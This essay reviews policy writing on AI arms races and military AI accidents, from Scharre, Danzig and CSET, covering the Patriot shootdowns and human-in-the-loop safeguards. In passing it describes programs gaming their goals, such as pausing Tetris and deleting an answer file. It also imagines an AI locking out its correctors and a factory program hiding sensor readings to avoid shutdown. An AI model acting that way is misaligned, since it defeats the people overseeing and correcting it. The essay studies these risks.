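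Later models differ on how reassuring this is. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a race to very low safety is unlikely because the competitors have better options, such as drawing lots over who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. These options require competitors who can make agreements and keep them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, since its players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. The intuition is that a player who expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't escape the catastrophe by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The danger can be serious even if officials are less fatalistic than these players. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race could lead officials to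 accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Race rhetoric and its critics

Within eleven weeks of Putin's remark, two Cambridge researchers had examined the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

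They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead. So calmer language won't slow a rival that is already racing, but it might help if the rival is mainly afraid that you are racing, especially if you also do something to make it believable.

Scharre made a similar case to a much larger audience in *Killer Apps*. He wrote that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems. For example, a government with a program that could break into enemy networks undetected might cut its testing short if it suspected that an adversary was developing something similar. He proposed more money for safety research, teams that would attack a system before an enemy did, and talks with China and Russia. He concluded that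 the worst outcome of a race for the United States would be a world in which nobody won.

This reasoning resembles the race model's, but the disaster is smaller. Scharre had accidents with unreliable narrow AI in mind, and he assured readers that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising". Yet he also described a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris just before losing, and another that got a perfect score by deleting the file of correct answers. Without rebelling, each program had found an unwelcome way to do what it was built to do, which is also how Bostrom's disasters begin. Scharre counted these as failures of reliability and did not ask what would happen if the programs were much more capable.

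Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) is more technical. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that countries are competing to use it in many industries. It also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry, by more than 10% a year where 4 or 5% is normal. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that in a single year would have increased the total budget by only 0.7%.

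This is a persuasive argument about terminology, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the competition is, and Scharre didn't think it did. A race between private companies to build general AI, however reckless, would not count as an arms race under Wallace's test, because their spending never appears in a defence budget.

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which means that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He gave speed as an example. Robert Work, the architect of the Third Offset, had asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors used machines that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more of its forces to keep up, until the fighting moved too fast for any commander to direct or stop. Stock exchanges halt automated trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator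 can do the same for countries at war. People could lose control of a war in this way even if all the machines involved were narrow AI.

His best evidence about haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors to fly like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. The programme was under pressure to keep to its schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow around the rotors. The same airflow later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

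An ordinary budget deadline was enough to do this to the Osprey, which had no foreign competitor to beat. Scharre inferred that a perceived race with China could do worse. That seems right, although the Osprey also shows that the pressure to hurry would remain even if talk of a race ended. He added that armed forces tolerate a lot of risk. Accidents accounted for nearly a third of US military deaths between 2006 and 2020. An institution used to losses on that scale may be slow to recognise a kind of accident that must not happen even once.

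### The case for urgency

Many officials thought the greater danger was that the United States would move too slowly. Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, wrote in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". In 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang had said in a televised debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) grouped Yang with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. They accepted part of what Yang and the commission argued about China but still wanted a mixture of competition and cooperation.

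Others defended the term "arms race". The National Interest's *Explained* drew on the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who saw AI as the centre of a superpower arms race and worried that there were no controls, or even talks, on what it meant for strategic stability. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) also used the frame, but predicted many overlapping arms races among numerous countries instead of one between the United States and China. Under the race model, having many overlapping races would be more dangerous.

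Those who wanted the United States to move quickly on military AI had good reasons. China's plan called for civilian advances in AI to be used by the armed forces, including to support commanders' decisions, so China would not have paused its military AI work if the United States had. Scharre agreed with much of this and wanted the United States to keep competing. He objected only that US officials talked a great deal about speed and very little about risk.

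The race model even gives them an argument for staying ahead. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the team in second place. With enmity $e$ at 1, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, while a lead of 0.4 allows 0.4. A country that is far ahead can therefore be more careful than one that is barely ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of competition between states, supports the same conclusion for bitter rivals, since a laggard close behind is more willing to gamble on a risky technology than one far behind.

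But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and the arms-race frame discourages that. Someone who counts every month of delay as a loss will want to use a lead to get further ahead.

The lead may also be hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the prize may be worth less than the racers think. A Hoover Institution essay, which does not treat US-Chinese rivalry as bad in itself, suggests that something similar had already happened with AI in general. Early American steps towards a national AI strategy appear to have made Beijing more worried about falling behind. China published its plan in July 2017. American concern about China's rise in AI then added to the calls for a US strategy, and the White House launched its American AI Initiative in February 2019.

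## 2018 to 2022: think-tank reports leave general AI out of scope

Analysts who wrote about an AI race also had to explain to policymakers what AI was. Most distinguished narrow AI, which existed, from general AI, which did not, and wrote only about narrow AI. Their reports are easy to confuse because several share a title. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service, the Atlantic Council and CSIS all published work called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a year after Allen and Chan's study of the same name.

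An author could use the distinction between narrow and general AI to limit a report's scope ("this report covers existing systems"), to forecast ("general AI is decades away"), or to make a claim about danger ("only general AI could threaten humanity, so narrow AI cannot"). These examples are invented. Every report has to leave something out, so limiting the scope needs no defence, but a forecast needs evidence. The claim about danger doesn't follow from the distinction, however good the forecast is.

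### Limits on scope

The most explicit scope limit is in a footnote to *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study of the ethics of military AI for the US Air Force. The study covered military uses of AI that might emerge within 10 to 15 years. In the footnote, Morgan and colleagues wrote that they were dealing with near-term risks, as opposed to the "long-term, potentially existential threats" that some people expected from AGI, and referred interested readers to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The 29 experts they interviewed included Miles Brundage, who had defended Bostrom's book in 2015, and Edward Geist, who had attacked it that year, so they had met people who knew the extinction argument well. They probably left those threats out because they fell outside the research question, and the footnote isn't evidence that they thought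 the risk unreal.

The word "long-term" in this footnote is itself a small forecast. RAND did the research in 2017 and 2018, so a 15-year period would have run to about 2033, and general AI could have arrived within it. The experts disagreed widely about whether and when AI would transform war.

Michael Horowitz was more explicit about his reasons in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, his May 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review. He considered only how "narrow applications of artificial intelligence" might affect international competition and the balance of power, because he thought such applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. He also stated what he was leaving out, including Bostrom's point that a superintelligence might eliminate people as an "inadvertent consequence of its programming".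 He didn't claim to know when such a machine might arrive.

A month later Horowitz and Paul Scharre published a CNAS primer, *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018). They described current systems as narrow, "as opposed to hypothetical future 'general' AI systems" that could apply their expertise more widely. A person can make coffee, take a call from work and then put a toddler's shoes on, but no machine could switch between tasks like that. They gave no date for general AI. They called progress towards more general-purpose systems a "key variable" in a highly uncertain future, but did not explain what policymakers should do if that progress came quickly.

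The next report in the series, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, came out in July 2018 and does not explicitly set general AI aside. It mentions narrow AI in passing and otherwise refers only to "AI." Only a year earlier, one of its six authors, Greg Allen, had co-written the Belfer Center's warning that superintelligence might threaten human existence, so the July report is not evidence that all six dismissed the risk.

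### "Many decades"

In April 2018, Daniel Hoadley and Nathan Lucas of the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, wrote, "Experts generally agree that it will be many decades before the field advances" to general AI. They cited only the 2016 White House report, which had been more guarded. They changed its "at least decades" to "many decades", attributed the forecast to experts in general rather than private-sector experts, and left out the report's range of expert opinion, which began in 2030.

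A month later, Horowitz wrote that "even experts disagree" about whether an AI able to outpace people would emerge fairly soon or was still hundreds of years away. He cited surveys in which half of AI researchers thought a machine could write a best-selling book by 2049, and three-quarters thought it could by 2090. The two statements are compatible, because a typical expert may well have expected a wait of decades. But "generally agree" leaves out the minority who expected general AI sooner, and a defence planner would want to know about them.

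The service revised its report several times, updating the spending figures but barely changing the forecast. The January 2019 version made only a small change to the forecast's wording. The November 2019 version estimated US venture capital for AI at $8 billion in 2018. The November 2020 version replaced this with $18.5 billion for 2019 and raised the figure for the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending from $927 million to $2.5 billion, though the new total included autonomy. The forecast was still "many decades". Its footnote still read "Ibid.", with the same page numbers as in 2018, but someone had added another footnote just above it, so the forecast now appeared to rest on a Pentagon primer by Greg Allen instead of the White House report. This was probably an editing slip, and it suggests that nobody had rechecked the evidence.

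In *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), Larry Lewis made a similar forecast and cited more sources for it, though not much better ones. Lewis worked at CNA, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy and is unrelated to CNAS. He called general AI "still a distant goal, if it is achievable at all", citing the Stanford panel that JASON had used, one AI researcher's estimate of 50 to 250 years, and a doubt that the novelist Isaac Asimov expressed in a 1985 NASA publication.

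Lewis also wrote that incremental improvements in AI tended to come faster than people expected, whereas revolutionary developments such as general AI had repeatedly failed to arrive. That was a fair description of the field's history, but using it as a forecast assumes that general AI could not result from many incremental improvements.

### From narrow to harmless

Lewis came closest to claiming that narrow AI could not threaten humanity, though none of these authors quite said so. He wrote that "apocalyptic concerns about AI center on general AI", which for the time being could "only be found in science fiction". He called narrow systems "tools rather than independent actors" because they had no will or intent. To illustrate the danger of worrying about the wrong thing, he cited the oil company BP, whose chief executive made staff put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years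 before its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

Lewis thought that narrow AI carried serious risks and that general AI was worth discussing early. He wanted separate debates about the two because their risks and timelines differed. But he judged the usual fears about military AI by how many civilians and friendly troops might die by mistake, and on that basis found the real risk low. This is a sensible way to assess a weapon, but it is little help in assessing the first fear he listed, the end of the world.

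Even if only a general AI could decide to act against humanity, narrow AI could still contribute to a catastrophe without any intentions of its own. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis 2019) gives an example. Zachary Davis, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear-weapons laboratories, remarked that general AI "stimulates intriguing science fiction" about cyborgs and robot armies, then turned to the narrow AI that already existed. He described a danger much like the one Geist and Lohn had studied, in which narrow AI undermines nuclear deterrence by helping a country find its enemy's mobile missiles. He added that AI could also improve missile defences, which might shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

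This also confuses breadth with agency. "General" describes how many kinds of task a system can do, not whether it pursues a goal in ways its owner didn't want, which narrow systems already did. The June CNAS primer lists examples, including a rule in a naval strategy game, evidently EURISKO's H59, that learned to take credit for other rules. Scharre and Horowitz also imagined a program that does only computer security and is meant to keep malicious software off a network. It might learn that people are a major source of such software and lock them out, including those who would need to correct it.

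Someone could still unplug a program that understood only computer security, and the program would not anticipate it. Taking over the world would probably require broad abilities, so Lewis had a point. But that is a reason to watch how broad the abilities of AI systems are becoming and how easily people can stop those systems, not a reason to relax because today's systems are called narrow.

The July CNAS report used the word "narrow" very broadly, perhaps inadvertently. In its bleakest economic scenario, "one effect of narrow AI" is that people lose much of their economic value, as horses did after the industrial revolutions. This would require narrow systems to master a great deal of work, including many of the routine tasks of lawyers, doctors and bankers. Together, such systems would have much the same effect on the economy as a general one, and would count as transformative AI in the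 usual sense.

### AlphaZero, GPT-3 and Gato

Three systems of the period tested whether the distinction between narrow and general AI was clear enough to be useful. In December 2017 Google DeepMind released AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm that mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The June CNAS primer classified AlphaZero as narrow because DeepMind had to train a separate version for each game, and no version could use what another had learned.

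That is correct about the trained programs, but the learning method was less narrow, since it worked for all three games. The chess version surpassed the best human play after four hours of practice. Lewis observed that DeepMind's earlier Go programs would have to retrain from scratch if the rules or board size changed. That matters much less when retraining takes a few hours. A more serious limitation was that games have exact rules and a computer can simulate them perfectly, which it can't do for a war.

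The primer also described a system that was harder to classify as narrow. In February 2018 DeepMind had trained one program to do 30 different tasks in a simulated environment. It learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, and practice at some tasks improved its performance at others. The program would still count as narrow if the whole simulated environment were treated as a single domain, but that definition of a domain is broad enough to include almost anything.

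OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made this problem much worse. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. But to continue the sentence "The French word for cheese is", a program needs some French, and to continue "17 plus 25 equals" it needs some arithmetic. GPT-3 picked up many such abilities from the text it trained on. A user could type a few examples of a task, such as translating sentences or answering trivia questions, and GPT-3 would often complete new examples correctly without retraining. Its skill was uneven. It could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly but usually got five-digit sums wrong.

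In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same settings, it could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored over halfway between random and expert performance. Gato overcame one limitation the primer had noted in AlphaZero, the need for a separate version for each game. It only partly overcame the other, the difficulty of carrying knowledge from one task to another. Training on other tasks helped Gato learn some new ones but gave it no advantage in the Atari game *Boxing*.

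Where the three systems fall depends on whose definition one uses:

| System | CNAS: is its expertise confined to one domain? | Congressional Research Service: specific problems, or human level across a broad range? | Horowitz: where is it on the continuum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes, for each trained version | Specific problems | Narrow end |
| GPT-3 | Only if all text is one domain | Neither | Middle |
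| Gato | No | Neither | Middle |

The Congressional Research Service had the most trouble because it combined breadth and skill in one distinction. Its definitions had no category for systems that were broad but not very skilled, such as GPT-3 and Gato. The November 2020 version of its report, published about five months after OpenAI described GPT-3, still classed "all current AI systems" as narrow. Under this scheme, AI would have counted as narrow, however broad it became, until it reached human level.

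GPT-3 fit better on Horowitz's continuum, which placed "transformative AI" between narrow AI and superintelligence. He used the term for systems that go beyond a single narrow task but fall short of superintelligence, referring to their breadth rather than their effect on society. His article set aside both transformative AI and superintelligence, so GPT-3 was outside its scope.

The analysts changed their wording little between 2018 and 2020. RAND released its study in March 2020 with a warning that the 2018 research no longer reflected the current state of the subject, but it kept the footnote on AGI. In *Policy Roundtable*, an introduction to essays from a colloquium at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues repeated the 2018 point about AlphaZero and added that some of AI's biggest effects on peace and security would come "not from superintelligence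 or 'killer robots'" but from trusting algorithms with human decisions. All these texts appeared before Gato. By 2025 Perry World House was publishing the essays by Kreps and colleagues, whose contributors debated whether the greatest risks lay in an "ambiguous pre-AGI period", which a simple division into narrow and general AI doesn't allow for.

### Why analysts needed the distinction

Despite these faults, analysts had good reason to leave general AI out of scope. Davis complained that "AI" had become as vague as "cyber", a word people used for everything from computer networks to bullying. He thought this caused confusion, particularly about how revolutionary the technology was.

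In October 2018, Kroenig and Kazteridis addressed an Atlantic Council memo to the "US National Security Community". They didn't distinguish narrow from general AI, so they never explicitly set general AI aside. They wrote that AI gives machines the ability to do "complex thinking" and that machines "can program themselves". In a paragraph on armed drones, they mentioned warnings that "killer robots" could threaten "humans' very existence", then moved on to forged videos. They didn't make clear whether the threat came from drones that choose their own targets or from something far more capable, or whether they believed in it themselves.

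Confusion of this kind can lead a government to buy the wrong things, because an official who thinks of AI as one general ability will expect success at one job to carry over to the next. In her Perry World House essay, the engineer Missy Cummings gave two examples of success that did not carry over. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but was widely judged a failure in medicine. An image-recognition program could identify ordinary road vehicles in normal positions, but when researchers turned them to unusual angles, it labelled them as a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. CSIS gave a similar warning in November 2018, describing AI as "highly problem-specific and context-dependent".

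Thinking about narrow systems also gave regulators questions they could answer. Lewis pointed out that a machine might easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, yet fail to tell an insurgent from a local man carrying a gun for self-defence. He would have allowed its use only for the job it could do, and held commanders responsible for it as they are for a cruise missile. He drew his ethical standard from philosophers who asked whether a machine would put civilians at less risk than a human soldier would. Tests can help answer that question for a particular weapon in a particular setting, but they can't show whether "AI" in general is safe.

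This approach works best for systems that already exist, but armed forces also have to order equipment years ahead. Lewis noted that a US weapons programme took an average of 91 months from the first analysis of needs to the first usable system. A programme that began when his paper came out in August 2018 and took the average time would have delivered in March 2026. These reports explained well what AI could do in 2018, but the statement that "all current AI is narrow" didn't help programme managers judge how broad AI might be by the time their system was ready.

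## 2016 to 2022: studies of catastrophic accidents with military AI

Some analysts who wrote only about existing or near-term AI still expected it to cause catastrophes. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, was one of the most senior. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS, he predicted that, more than once, the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". He used loss of control broadly, to include accidents, sabotage and unplanned interactions between systems as well as machines that people can no longer stop.

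### Superiority and security

Danzig accepted that the United States should try to have better technology than its rivals, but he warned that superiority was not the same as security. Superiority is usually defended as a way to deter attacks, but it can't deter accidents. New military technology also tends to spread quickly, often to countries that spend less on safety, and a computer virus or pathogen that one of them releases by mistake could harm Americans too, so winning a technology race could leave the United States in more danger.

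Danzig was particularly worried about interactions, which multiply faster than the systems themselves. If any two systems might affect each other, then $n$ systems make

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Most pairs will be harmless, but someone has to find out which ones aren't, and no country can test its systems against ones that its enemies keep secret.

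Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) describes one of his historical cases, the outbreak of the First World War. Railways and telegraphs let governments deploy huge armies quickly, which put pressure on each to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The head of the army's railway section later wrote a book arguing that his staff could have done it. If the section head was right, the Kaiser's problem was that he couldn't check what his experts told him. A leader who depends on an AI system's analysis would have much the same problem.

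Danzig also told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons had been easier to control than AI would be, because they can't think, copy themselves or change their own code. Bostrom's argument depends on the same differences. But Danzig considered a hostile military AI an extreme case and simple error far more likely. "Error is as important as malevolence," he said. A badly written goal is also a designer's error, so Danzig could have treated extinction as the worst accident of the kind he described.

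His main recommendations were practical:

- The Pentagon should plan for accidents and sabotage, and move some of the effort it puts into preparing for deliberate attacks.
- Designers should assume that systems will fail, and build in ways to limit the damage. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment, had a date after which it shut down.
- The United States should work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties.

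Danzig's report also reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, who had sponsored Allen and Chan's study, used at IARPA before starting a research programme. Its six items include how soon a rival or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the programme. These are good questions that few research agencies ask, but none of them covers what would happen if the technology failed under American control, which was half of Danzig's point.

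### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two years earlier, CNAS had published a more detailed account of how such accidents happen. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory to weapons that would choose their own targets. The theory concerns systems that are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that accidents in such systems may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period.

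His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling didn't work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the indicator light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

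Scharre found the same pattern in the Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, during the invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Three safeguards had failed:

1. The Patriot's software mistook the aircraft for a missile of the kind that attacks radars.
2. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves didn't work properly.
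3. The human operator, who had to approve the shot, accepted the computer's answer.

The Army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was still set to fire automatically, so the switch caused it to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators never established why it homed in on that aircraft.

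The second accident fits Perrow's theory well, since it combined a phantom missile, a precaution against the previous accident and a setting the operator had forgotten or not known about. The first fits less well, because the friendly-aircraft signal had already performed badly in many training exercises. A Pentagon task force said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Scharre himself blamed poor design and training.

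*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents with military software depend heavily on how armed forces buy it, an explanation that fits the Tornado case better. If users can comment on a system only during the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and they end up with confusing controls and hidden faults. One of the paper's examples is an earlier Patriot failure, when a battery in Saudi Arabia did not intercept a Scud missile in 1991. The battery's clock had drifted by about a third of a second after running continuously for 100 hours, longer than its designers had expected.

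These explanations lead to different policies. If the Pentagon's buying habits cause most accidents, it can reform those habits and keep the weapons. If complex systems are inherently prone to accidents, reform will help only up to a point, and governments may have to give up some systems, as Perrow was prepared to recommend.

### Rare failures

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Measured against the number of chances for error, the system was very reliable. With 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, Patriots had millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy. If there were two million, the two shootdowns amount to one fatal mistake per million opportunities.

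Testing could hardly have established such a low rate in advance. Suppose the true chance of a mistake on each occasion is $p$. The chance of getting through $n$ tests without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $p$, testers need this to be 0.05 or less, which means

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a weapon's error rate is no higher than one in a million would take three million tests without a mistake, in conditions like those of a future war. Scharre pointed out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces would sound safe to most officials, but would produce hundreds of such accidents in a weapon used on the scale of the Patriot missile system.

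People inside an organisation may also disagree widely about the size of a small risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 flights after Challenger.

Some organisations do manage dangerous technology well. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents and other non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubted that every military service in many countries could match this with autonomous weapons. Russia's submarines, for example, had a much worse record. Airlines are a better example of success, because flying became much safer as aircraft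 became more complex. But airlines learned from many separate crashes, which would be impossible with a technology whose first serious accident killed the people who needed to learn from it.

### A mistake that every copy makes

Scharre was concerned about how much damage a failing autonomous weapon could do before someone intervened. He did not claim that such weapons would fail more often than soldiers. An American HARM missile, for instance, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has picked out. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can spend more than two and a half hours searching a wide area for radars. Even if both use the same faulty software, the Harpy is more likely to come across the wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

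Copies of the same software also share its flaws. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of making a particular mistake in battle, about ten will make it, and there is no realistic chance that all of them will. If 1,000 weapons run one program that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that produces the same mistake, the average number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 weapons make it at once. Scharre called the result "mass fratricide" and noted that an enemy who found such a flaw could trigger it deliberately.

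The same reasoning would apply to a general AI that ran as many copies, and it doesn't depend on how intelligent the copies are.

### The person who approves the shot

Scharre and Danzig disagreed about the most popular safeguard, keeping a person "in the loop" to approve each use of force. Scharre thought it valuable. Danzig thought its benefit was small and shrinking, because people in modern war see the battlefield mostly through computers, and an operator who gets all their information from a machine can't independently check it.

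The Tornado case illustrates Danzig's point. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three safeguards fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. If the operator always agrees with the computer, there are only two working safeguards, and both fail together once in 100 times. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita still saw this habit as a threat to people's control of AI.

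Scharre knew about the habit but drew a different lesson. The operators failed to prevent either shootdown, but they stopped firing afterwards, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on to hit many more aircraft. A person who fails to prevent the first mistake can therefore still prevent later ones. This helps in air defence but not with a decision to launch nuclear weapons, because there may be only one mistake.

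The best evidence that a person can also prevent a first mistake is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov caught the error because he knew something about American strategy that had not come from the computer. An officer with a more convincing warning, or less time, might not have doubted it.

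In a 2016 study, Scharre drew on the 2010 stock market crash to describe a "flash war", a conflict that moves too fast for its commanders to control. Stock exchanges rely on automatic trading halts, more than 1,000 of which were triggered on one day in August 2015. Armies would have to build similar safeguards themselves and trust an enemy not to take advantage of the pause.

### Talks with rivals

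Later studies developed Danzig's suggestion of working with opponents. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania wrote a 2019 policy brief for CSET on AI safety among the great powers, and summarised their proposals in a CSET article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*. They opened the article by asking readers to imagine that Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027, had strayed into another country's waters.

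Imbrie and Kania wanted Americans, Russians and Chinese to begin by agreeing on definitions. Experts meeting unofficially could then discuss technical problems, including reward hacking (when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted) and ways for people to supervise systems they can't check constantly. Bostrom's institute had recommended research on both topics to the White House in 2016. By 2020, Imbrie and Kania had proposed them as subjects for talks between nuclear powers, without mentioning superintelligence.

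Imbrie and Kania suggested sharing fail-safe mechanisms. As a precedent, they cited permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States offered to share during the Cold War. These locks are fairly easy to share because they make a weapon safer without making it more destructive. Sharing fail-safe mechanisms also largely avoids the risk of improving a rival's weapons, because a reliable way to stop a weapon does little to help it hit a target.

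In a January 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre considered a wider range of confidence-building measures, which are steps such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises that reduce misunderstandings without limiting what anyone may build. They assumed that armed forces would keep adopting AI because none wants inferior weapons, and they described the benefits and drawbacks of each measure. One idea was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Another was a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches.

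Such measures suit the accidents these studies describe. If a drone strays across a border, its owner can call the other side, explain that it has malfunctioned and help to stop it. A call would not be useful if the owner could not stop the machine.

### Getting exactly what you ask for

The study closest to the extinction argument was CSET's *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, July 2021), which divided failures into three types. Robustness failures happen when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In specification failures, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers intended. In assurance failures, people can't properly monitor or control the system while it is running.

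They illustrated these with invented cases based mostly on real incidents. In one, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors, which Chinese commanders take for an attack. The case closely resembles the 1983 false alarm, except that nobody checks the warning before the system responds.

Their best example of a specification failure involves a computer chip factory. Its managers tell a new program, Optimizr, to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. The program overheats and wrecks the factory's six lithography machines, worth over $100 million each. This leaves the packaging line with nothing to package, so it has few unplanned outages. The program was not hacked and did not malfunction, but it achieved its stated goal by a method that its owners would never have approved.

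Arnold and Toner quoted the prominent researcher Stuart Russell, who had compared AI to a magic genie: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Russell wrote this in 2014 in a comment about the dangers of superintelligent machines.

Optimizr has no reason to resist its owners. It has no information about its managers, so it would do nothing to stop them from switching it off. If it could also predict what people will do, it might work out that the managers would shut it down as soon as the machines began to overheat. Shutting it down would leave the packaging line running and liable to outages, so hiding the temperature readings would help it achieve its goal, even though nobody had changed that goal or added a wish to survive. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applied to a factory, and the accident studies have no equivalent of it. The built-in off switch that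 Danzig uses as an example worked on Stuxnet because Stuxnet could not anticipate the switch and had no reason to remove it.

The other missing element is harm without a natural limit. In Scharre's worst case, a weapon attacks the wrong targets until its ammunition runs out. Even if every weapon of that type does the same, the number an army has deployed limits the total damage. Bostrom's machine, by contrast, keeps acquiring more resources. Nuclear war is a partial exception because a small software error could lead to global damage, but the arsenals already exist and people would do most of the firing.

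The two arguments also differ on what makes AI dangerous. Scharre worried mainly about "brittleness", a program's inability to step outside its instructions and use common sense. He wrote in a footnote that artificial general intelligence might in theory adapt to new situations but would bring "other potentially more serious challenges", and referred readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The accidents Scharre described might therefore become less common as AI improves, while the danger Bostrom described would grow. Pressure to deploy early, which Scharre later discussed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, increases both risks.

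### Two groups of researchers

Scharre's 54-page study mentions Bostrom's book only in that footnote. Matthijs Maas, a co-author of the Hague study, examined military AI again with Kayla Matteucci and Di Cooke in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022). They found that specialists in global catastrophes had, in turn, paid little attention to military AI.

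Maas, Matteucci and Cooke assessed two scenarios in which military AI might itself cause a global catastrophe. They worried about swarms of autonomous weapons, but thought the cost and difficulty of producing enough drones would keep swarms from rivaling existing weapons of mass destruction in the near term. They considered the use of AI in and around nuclear forces much more dangerous, and described six ways it could make escalation more likely. Many of the people best placed to study those dangers worked at security think tanks, where Geist and Lohn had been writing about them since 2018.

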